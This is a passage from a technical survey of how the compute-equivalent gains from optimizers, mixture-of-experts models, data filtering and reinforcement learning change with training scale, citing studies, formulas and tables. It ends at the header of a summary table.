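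Batch size complicates the comparison because developers usually increase it along with model size. In the Nvidia experiments, AdamW got worse beyond a certain batch size, while Muon and SOAP remained stable. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) retuned each optimizer at each batch size. With Hyperball added to all of them, a variant of SOAP had the lowest loss at 128,000 tokens per batch and Shampoo had the lowest at 2 million. At 1 million, the two were almost equal. An experimenter who enlarges the model and the batch together could easily mistake this reversal for an effect of model size.

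Larger batches also affect how much training time Muon saves. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data. But Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time, and AdamW did better on the language models when both had the same amount of time. An optimizer runs once per batch, so it takes up a smaller share of training time when each batch holds more tokens. Even if Muon's gain per token is constant, the time it saves can grow with the size of the run.

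SOAP can fail in a large run. The standard version saves time by updating its axes only every ten steps or so. Khona and colleagues found that this caused temporary spikes in the loss of a 621-million-parameter model and made training break down at 8 billion parameters. Updating the axes at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem.

### Longer training

Developers can also spend more compute by training on more text instead of enlarging the model, and they often do because smaller models are cheaper to run. More text can affect an optimizer's gain differently than a larger model does. Wen and colleagues found that the gains of Muon, SOAP and a related method rose as training data increased from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, but fell as model size increased.

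In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that SOAP beat AdamW on a 720-million-parameter model in runs of up to about 20 tokens per parameter, but AdamW overtook it in longer runs. They had tuned most settings near 20 tokens per parameter and kept them for the longer runs. When they retuned a smaller model for long training, SOAP and Muon gained ground on the leading optimizer, so the reversal may partly reflect settings tuned for shorter runs.

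*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) covers the widest range of training lengths and has the most careful tuning. Everett and Qiu trained models of 51 to 253 million parameters for up to 256 times the compute-optimal length, searched for the best learning rate at every length, and reduced the weight decay per step roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the length. Over most of the range, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP, with no clear trend. The ratio for SOAP rose to about 1.9 at 128 times the compute-optimal length, but only the smallest model was trained that long.

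One optimizer, ADANA, did show a gain that grew with scale. AdamW's momentum has a fixed memory, and with β₁ = 0.9 a gradient influences updates for about ten steps. ADANA lengthens this memory as training proceeds. This probably helps because a network learns the strongest patterns first, and the faint ones that remain are visible only in an average over many batches. Everett and Qiu also reduced the weight decay over time and shortened the memory again at the end of training, when the learning rate approaches zero.

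When ADANA trained for f times the compute-optimal length, AdamW needed a length proportional to f^1.15 to f^1.20 to match it, depending on the model and the form of weight decay. ADANA's gain therefore grows as f^0.15 to f^0.20, or by 40 to 60 per cent with each tenfold increase in its training length. A theory of a much simpler learning problem had predicted that AdamW's required length would grow as f^1.15. By comparison, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. ADANA's gain kept growing even when the researchers retuned AdamW's memory for every training length, so a poorly chosen fixed memory does not explain the growth.

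However, ADANA overtook Muon only in the longest runs. At twice the compute-optimal length, Muon needed only about 60 per cent as many tokens to reach the same loss. The evidence from the longest runs is also limited, because the 253-million-parameter model stopped at 8 times the compute-optimal length and some comparisons extrapolate AdamW's curve beyond its best measured loss. ADANA also starts to lose efficiency at smaller batch sizes than AdamW does.

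When the model and the training text grow together, the best-supported estimate for Muon is a roughly constant gain of about 1.4. The reported decline probably comes mostly from how Muon's settings were scaled. When only the training gets longer, Muon's gain again seems constant, and ADANA is the only good candidate for a gain that grows. Nobody has yet shown whether ADANA's gain also grows with model size, because the tests covered only a fivefold range of sizes, up to 253 million parameters.

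## Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter to process every token, so a larger model takes more compute per token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by storing many sub-networks, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. This design saves training compute, but researchers have disagreed about whether the saving shrinks, stays constant or grows as training runs get larger.

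### Experts and routers

The experts replace the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. Each expert is itself a feed-forward layer. A router, which is little more than one extra matrix, turns a token's numbers x into a weight for every expert. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

output = g₁ · F₁(x) + … + g_k · F_k(x)

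Here F₁ to F_k are the chosen experts and g₁ to g_k are their weights. With 64 full-size experts and k = 1, the layer stores 64 times as many parameters as a dense one but does almost the same amount of computation. The model's size can therefore be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters N_act, which are the ones that process any given token. Only the active parameters count towards training compute, so C ≈ 6 · N_act · D.

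The activation ratio is the share of experts that process each token. Granularity measures how finely the developer has divided the experts. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) defines it as the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 8, eight narrow experts replace each full-size one, and the router picks eight experts instead of one. The number of active parameters stays the same, but in a model that started with 64 full-size experts, the router can now choose among about 10^17 combinations instead of 64. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen et al., 2025) uses a definition that gives half the value for the same expert, so its granularity of 12 corresponds to 24 under the first definition.

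### From a shrinking advantage to a growing one

The first large study expected the advantage to fade. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their formula is

log L = a · log N + b · log E + c · log N · log E + d

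where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. Both a and b are negative, so more parameters and more experts lower the loss. But c is positive, so experts help less as N grows. With the best routing method, the fitted constants imply that 128 experts make a model with 5 million active parameters as good as a dense one about eleven times its size. At 1.3 billion active parameters, the factor is only about four. The advantage would disappear at 937 billion active parameters, or at around 84 billion with the two weaker routing methods.

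Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. A model with 937 billion active parameters would get only 0.14 tokens per active parameter, and if it had 64 full-size experts, each would train on only about 2 billion tokens. A fixed amount of text therefore limits a mixture of experts more than a dense model. They warned that the cutoffs depend heavily on the number of tokens and should rise with more training.

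Krajewski and colleagues let the training length vary. In over 100 runs, they trained models on 16 to 130 billion tokens at granularities from 1 to 16, keeping the expert layers at 64 times their active size. Their formula adds granularity G to the Chinchilla formula:

L = c + (g / G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

Finer experts reduce the model-size term. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws in a table. Only the law by Clark and colleagues omits the amount of training text, and only the one by Krajewski and colleagues includes granularity, or how fine the experts are.

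When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best model size, training length and granularity for each compute budget, the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models grew with compute. A mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and they projected a factor of more than 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. One reason is that the compute used for routing, relative to the rest of the network, is proportional to the number of experts divided by the model's width, so wide models can use finer experts. The best granularity rises from 8 at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 64 at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

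The projection to 10^25 FLOP is weak, however. At a fixed granularity, the fitted constants imply compute exponents of 0.0645 for the mixture of experts and 0.0632 for the dense model, and the gain's growth is very sensitive to the small difference between them. The published constants are rounded, and they give a factor of about 28 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of more than 40. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.37 at that budget, which is below the usual estimates of the irreducible loss of web text. Those estimates depend on the text and tokenizer, but the formula's irreducible loss of 0.47 looks far too low.

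### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured the gain more carefully. They call the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model "efficiency leverage" (EL). They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters, and began by finding the best learning rate, batch size and division of compute for each kind of model. Their fits imply that, at 10^22 FLOP, the best mixture of experts uses about 56 per cent of the dense model's compute per token and trains on 1.8 times as much text, which supports the explanation for the pessimistic forecast. They then varied one design feature at a time, at budgets up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

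The loss fell steadily as the activation ratio fell, down to 0.8 per cent, the lowest they tried. Granularity had an optimum at around 12, and the leverage rose with compute. One formula combines these results:

EL = Â^(a + d · log C + β · log G + γ · (log G)²)

C is training compute, G is granularity, and Â is the activation ratio A corrected for diminishing returns, which comes to about A + 0.016. The other constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. The formula reproduces the published predictions if the logarithms are to base 10 for C and base 2 for G. The term with C makes the exponent more negative as compute grows, which increases the gain because Â is below 1. The table shows the results at a granularity of 12.

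| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain with 12.5% of experts active | Gain with 3.1% active | Gain with 0.8% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10^20 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10^22 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 10^24 | 4.8 | 12 | 20 |

Sparser models have larger gains, and their gains grow faster with compute. With 3.1 per cent of experts active, the gain rises by 26 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. By comparison, the gain rises by about 10 per cent for small changes to the transformer and 2.4-fold for the change from the LSTM to the transformer.

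Tian and colleagues checked the formula by fitting it only to results with a gain below 6, and it also predicted the larger gains well. Those results came from the same range of budgets, so the rows at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are extrapolations. The formula also assumes that the features of the design act mostly independently, which they did not test.

The prediction of a gain above 7 at 10^22 FLOP was tested on a larger pair of models. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and an activation ratio of 3.4 per cent, while the dense model has 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about 7.2 times as much compute. The dense model learned faster at first, but the final losses differed by only about 0.01. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, that difference corresponds to about 15 per cent in model size, so a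 gain of roughly 7 seems right for this pair.

The mixture-of-experts model also had a slightly higher average benchmark score (45.5 against 44.0), although it did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). Neither run was compute-optimal, since the dense model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter and Ling-mini-beta on nearly 1,200 per active parameter. The test therefore measures how much the design saves when developers train small models for a long time, as they often do. The saving could be different between two compute-optimal models.

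A gain of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP is also much smaller than the factor of 20 that Krajewski and colleagues found. Their models were sparser, with an activation ratio of about 1.6 per cent, but the leverage formula gives a gain of only about 5.5 for that design. Tian and colleagues tuned their training settings for each compute budget, and they point out that the earlier study used the same settings in all its experiments. If those settings suited the dense models badly, the factor of 20 is partly a result of poor tuning, as with some of the early gains reported for optimizers.

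### Exponents or constants

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted dense models and mixtures of experts with a single formula:

L = a · Ê^δ · N^(α + γ · ln Ê) + b · Ê^ω · D^(β + ζ · ln Ê) + c

N is again the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, with a correction like the one Clark and colleagues used. The number of experts can change the exponents for model size and training text as well as their coefficients. In over 280 runs with full-size experts and one active per token, the savings grew with both compute and the number of experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues illustrate their measure with a 40 per cent saving at 10^20 FLOP, a gain of about 1.7. This is far below the gains for finer experts, but the gains with full-size experts also grow with scale, so fine-grained experts are not the only cause of the growth.

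A theoretical result seems to point the other way. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proved an upper limit on the error of a simplified mixture of experts trained on n examples. Leaving out constants and slowly varying factors, the limit is

N_act^(−2s/q) + N_act / n + T · k · log(e · M / k) / n

where s measures how smooth the target function is, q is the number of dimensions the data effectively occupy, and M is the total number of experts, of which k are active. T is the number of layers times the length of the text. The powers are the same as for a dense model with N_act parameters. The total number of experts enters only through the logarithm, as a cost of choosing among them. If real models behaved like this, extra experts could change the constants but not the exponents.

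But the limit describes the worst case, and real models can do better. In small experiments with four active experts, Zoubeirou a Mayaki found that raising the total number of experts from 16 to 64 cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, probably because the experts specialised. The proof does not capture this benefit and rules out very little about how the gain changes with scale, so the measured trends should be given more weight than the proof.

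### The dispute over the twofold gain

Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, one of the factors in their reconstructed total for the field. They did not measure this gain themselves, because routing is difficult to implement and balance in very small models. They relied on five earlier studies. Some of these found gains below twofold, and one reported a larger gain but without a controlled comparison at equal compute.

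In August 2026, Tillman objected in a piece for Forethought that the gain is probably more than twofold and grows strongly with compute, citing the sevenfold estimate at 10^22 FLOP and the twentyfold estimate at 10^20 FLOP. In a revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but exclude these because their study ends in 2023.

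The cut-off date is a good reason to exclude fine-grained experts, which researchers mostly developed from 2024 on. It's a weaker reason to treat the gain as constant, since Ludziejewski and colleagues found that compute savings grew with scale in an older design with full-size experts. A factor of two may be about right for that design near 10^20 FLOP. For current designs at 10^22 FLOP, a gain of around 7 has better support than 2 or 20.

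Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that shows no algorithmic progress relative to dense transformers, because the gain stays at a factor of two. If the gain instead grew as the leverage formula implies for models with 3.1 per cent of experts active, and compute budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, as they assume, the same series would show progress of about 15 per cent a year.

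### Memory and communication

All these gains are calculated as if equal FLOP meant equal cost, but inactive experts still take up memory. Ling-mini-beta stores nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it matched. Training takes even more memory because AdamW keeps running averages for the inactive parameters too. When the experts do not fit on one chip, the developer has to spread them over several, and each token's data must be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back. The chips do less useful computation per hour when they have to wait for this data.

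In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) estimated that with a fixed budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP and no other limit, the best model was the sparsest in their range, with 98.5 per cent of its parameters inactive for each token. They then considered a developer with four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days, and found that models with more than 96 per cent of parameters inactive ran too inefficiently to finish the planned training. The best model for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest model given the same time. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, getting the same reduction from more compute would take roughly one and a half times as much.

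Memory also matters after training. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts when the finished model and 16,000 tokens of stored keys and values must fit in a given amount of memory. In the table, a value of 1 means a dense model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (a consumer graphics card) | 80 GB (one H100 chip) | 640 GB (eight H100 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
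| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

For a fixed amount of memory, the best number of experts falls as training compute rises, because the active part of the model takes up more of that memory. Therefore, only developers whose memory grows with their compute can get the growing gains shown in the leverage table. A small developer who does a longer training run on the same few chips may gain less from a mixture-of-experts design than in a shorter run.

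Small developers can still benefit from using a few experts. In a test with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute, Ludziejewski and colleagues found that models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model. They also needed 36 and 61 per cent fewer FLOP per token at inference, respectively. Developers short of memory and fast connections between chips are at a disadvantage. A developer with plenty of both, but whose training runs are kept small by a legal limit on FLOP, could still use a very sparse model, because inactive experts add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

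## Training data and reinforcement learning

Researchers measured most of the gains described so far by comparing methods' loss on the same text, which works as long as both methods learn from the same data. If a developer switches from raw web pages to textbooks, the new model will predict textbooks better and forum posts worse, so the result depends on the test text. Reinforcement learning is even harder to judge by loss because it trains a model to solve tasks, and a model can get much better at mathematics without predicting web pages any better. Researchers therefore mostly evaluate both kinds of change by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

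Researchers can also calculate a compute-equivalent gain from benchmark scores, but scores are noisier than loss and flatten out near chance and near 100 per cent. Whether a change to the training data appears to help can also depend on the measure. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* examined a popular filter that keeps the web pages a classifier rates as most like a small high-quality collection. Models trained on those pages scored better on benchmarks but did not necessarily predict the high-quality collection any better.

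### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separated the effect of data from that of the rest of the training recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training schedule) and one public text corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

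The researchers trained combinations of the two at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, always with the same tokenizer, passage length and batch size. At each budget they searched for the best split between model size and data. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
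|---|---|---|
| New corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| New model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The joint gain of 15 is the yearly rate compounded over six years. It is much lower than 44, the product of the two separate gains. With the new corpus in place, the new recipe seems to multiply the gain by only about 1.25.

The researchers nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. At 3 × 10^18 FLOP, they tested all 49 combinations of corpus and recipe, and the sum of a corpus effect and a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But effects that add in scores don't necessarily multiply as compute savings, because scores don't rise evenly with compute. Scale dependence may also contribute, since a model with the new corpus reaches the old score with less than 10^18 FLOP, and a modern recipe may help less at that scale.

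The measurements are also noisy. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at 10^19 FLOP. The researchers ran each of the 49 combinations only once and tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to exceed their error bars. The Pile, a later and more varied corpus, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code help little with questions in ordinary English. The corpora might have ranked differently on a benchmark of programming or hard mathematics.

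The joint rate of 1.57 times a year is well below the threefold rate in some other estimates. The experiment starts after the switch to transformers, and its runs are too small and its passages too short for some later changes to matter. For instance, several of OLMo-2's changes mainly keep large runs stable. The researchers suggest that work on models has contributed more by making larger runs possible than by saving compute.

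The large share attributed to data supports an earlier argument by Beren Millidge, which Epoch AI considers the best case for crediting most measured algorithmic progress to data. Developers once trained models on largely uncurated web pages. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text (generated by other models), much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but is far more capable. But it was also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

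Epoch AI considers the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. However, some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress.

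Millidge's argument is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who trained all their models on the same text and so could not have detected a gain from better data. Epoch AI points out that better data could also make the scaling line steeper, in which case the gain from better data would depend on scale.

### Filtering in small and large runs

Filtering accounts for a large part of the improvement in public corpora, and it may work in the opposite direction. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText was large enough, so the experiment with seven corpora did not test what happens when good text runs out.

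In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) deliberately limited their data to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it in five ways.

| Filter | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages with a low score from a classifier for English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
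| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two common words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, and pages that fail similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Also duplicates and pages a classifier rates as low quality | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and looked for the lowest loss each version could reach with any amount of compute. They averaged the loss over three test texts: cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic writing. All three are cleaner than raw web pages, so this choice probably favours the filters.

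As compute rose, the unfiltered sample went from the worst dataset to the best. With a model of 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of catching up with four of the five filtered versions. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample.

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the sample, random strings of made-up words and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest model but did less damage to larger ones. At 330 million parameters, the shuffled pages eventually lowered the loss, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. Even in that case, the model was still improving after 100 billion training tokens. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a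 large enough model can learn something from it.

### Capacity and scarcity

A small model has limited capacity, so whatever it learns about spam and broken menus takes the place of something more useful. Mohri and colleagues show this with a simple linear model that can hold only r separate patterns. If the data contain ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest error it can reach is

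σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

The model keeps the r strongest patterns, useful or not, and its error includes all the others. Once r is as large as ρ, the sum has no terms and the junk adds no error. The result assumes that the model can identify the kind of text from the input. Large language models can often do this after a few words, but never at the first word of a document. In the tests with shuffled pages, the extra data gave no advantage on the first token.

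Spare capacity explains why filtering stops helping, but filtering does harm because it shrinks the dataset. A long run then has to repeat the data more often, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) described this trade-off between quality and quantity. A developer with enough compute to process six pools' worth of data might choose between six passes over the best pool and two passes over the best three. Which is better depends on the compute budget. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, expect heavily filtered datasets to become too small as budgets grow. The full DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, while a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion.

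Filtering can also fail for reasons unrelated to scale. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found early on that aggressive filtering could lower a model's benchmark scores. It suggested that this happens because a classifier's score is only a rough measure of quality, so selecting too strongly for a high score makes the data worse.

To find out when the reversal would affect real training runs, Mohri and colleagues enlarged the unfiltered sample to as much as 10 billion tokens and compared it with the filtered RefinedWeb version. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data overtook one trained on filtered data after about one pass over the smallest sample, three over a 2-billion-token sample, and ten over the largest. An 80-million-parameter model did so on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

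Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens puts the crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about a thousand times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. One version of the forecast uses a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, which at that budget implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters. The forecast extrapolates over a 24,000-fold increase in sample size, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

Filtering should still help at present budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of various sizes on 172 billion tokens and found that filtered text clearly beat a random selection on eight tasks. But the gain can shrink long before it reaches 1, the point at which filtering no longer helps, and strictly filtered text runs out sooner than loosely filtered text. The largest runs may therefore get less than the twelvefold data gain at 10^19 FLOP.

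The forecast also leaves out much of current practice. Mohri and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data or later training stages, and a small random sample contains fewer duplicates than the full archive. The experiment with seven corpora didn't cover synthetic text or new material from human experts either. Both add to the supply of good text, so their gains need not fade in the same way.

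### Learning from success

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model tries each problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the signal from attempt i is its advantage

advantage_i = r_i − mean(r)

where the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean covers all attempts at the same problem. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

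This gives a reason to expect scale dependence. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and makes G independent attempts, the chance that the problem provides any signal is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a signal from 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts wastes more than 98 per cent of its groups of attempts, while one that succeeds once in ten wastes less than a fifth. More pretraining (the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text) raises the success rate. Reinforcement learning might therefore improve a model hardly at all below some level of pretraining compute and a great deal above it.

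That level depends on how hard the problems are. *RLVE* (2025) notes that training can stall completely when problems are too easy or too hard, and it adjusts their difficulty to the model during training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reinforcement learning worked best on problems at the edge of what a model could already do. A developer with a weak model can therefore start with easier problems.

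Small models can also learn useful skills through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool, on a single machine with four GPUs. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 9 per cent to between 27 and 31 per cent, and to 35 per cent in the best run. Rewarding only exact answers worked worst and giving partial credit worked better, as one would expect if exact answers were rare at first.

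### Small models against large ones

An early comparison came from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first openly released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps directly on a base model with 32 billion parameters, which then performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model of the same size. The same base model did much better when trained on R1's written solutions instead, beating QwQ-32B-Preview by 4 to 23 points on five measures.

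A smaller model gains more from distillation from a strong teacher than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This is often taken as a sign that reinforcement learning needs a large model, though it is less direct evidence for that. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers the explanation that distillation brings in new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

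Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) complicate that explanation in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on several kinds of task. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. In mathematics, success on a single attempt usually rose while the share solved in 1,024 attempts fell. In their theory, reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, which is enough to produce both results. If so, the benefit depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

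The content of pretraining data matters as well as its amount. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models, which had strong pretraining in mathematics and science, generalised in those subjects even when trained with few examples or unreliable rewards. Llama models stopped improving early in every subject tested, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Better pretraining data may increase the gain from reinforcement learning, so comparisons between model families can confuse the effects of data and size.

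Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the largest set of experiments, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe the pass rate R of a given model after reinforcement learning with compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The pass rate starts at R₀ and levels off at A. C_mid is the compute at which half of the improvement has occurred, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well.

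The larger model, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher performance ceiling than the dense model with 8 billion parameters. It surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That figure excludes the compute used to pretrain both models, so it is not a compute-equivalent gain for training as a whole.

The gain from a better recipe for reinforcement learning can also depend on scale. Allowing the model to write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The gain from that change is infinite at a target of 0.55, because the old recipe never reaches it. In the final recipe, however, the same change made little difference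 to the 8-billion-parameter model, so its benefit depended on the rest of the recipe, as with changes to the transformer.

### The missing gain curve

No published study appears to measure how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with training compute, as some studies have done for pretraining. Forethought also found none, though it thinks strong scale dependence is rather likely. The gain is hard to isolate because reinforcement learning comes last, after many choices about data and earlier training that also affect the result. Another difficulty is that the main value of reinforcement learning may be in helping with unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

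Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a rough estimate of the gain for one generation of large models. It fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. On difficult science and mathematics questions, an ordinary model would need about 10 times as much pretraining compute, with individual estimates from 1 to 100 times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so training alone would be worth a factor of about 3.

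These figures are only as reliable as the benchmark scores behind them. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several widely cited improvements shrank or disappeared once the compared models had the same answering budget, prompts and test version.

The closest thing to a gain curve comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best move. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Within the range they studied, the success rate R followed

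R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The slope g is the improvement from a tenfold increase in that compute. It rose roughly in line with the logarithm of T, so models with more pretraining also learned faster from reinforcement learning.

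The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with total compute. The fitted formula puts it at about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters and 28 per cent at 680 million. At the best division, an extra FLOP is worth the same in either stage, so a 1 per cent increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth about a quarter as much as a 1 per cent increase in pretraining compute at the smaller size, and about two fifths as much at the larger.

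Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in text, using a model with 1 billion parameters at 14 stages of pretraining, from 10 to 200 billion tokens. With longer pretraining, the model scored higher in mathematics and improved faster. But part of the faster improvement may come from the scoring scale, because a very weak model's success rate can barely move at first and rises fastest in the middle of the range. The experiments also reached only about 10^21 FLOP.

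Evidence from larger models suggests that the effect weakens. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The failure rate fell as a power of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, with an exponent that depended on the number of parameters N:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

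Here K_max is the exponent's upper limit, and N₀ is the model size at which the exponent reaches half that limit. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters, and at small budgets the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The training barely improved performance on tasks outside mathematics and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

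Extrapolating any of these trends is risky. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted results in two computer games at up to a hundred times the compute of their smaller runs, but only after replacing the average game score with a rating based on which agent did better. In one game, the best model size shrank as compute grew over part of the range. They doubt that every task has a scaling law. For language models, the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with scale as long as the base model rarely succeeds. Once it succeeds often, further growth in the gain depends on a supply of harder problems that a program can still check.

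## What the cases add up to at small and at large scale

The table below sets out how the gain in each case changes with compute and how well researchers have established this.

| Change | What happens to the gain as compute grows | Range of the evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
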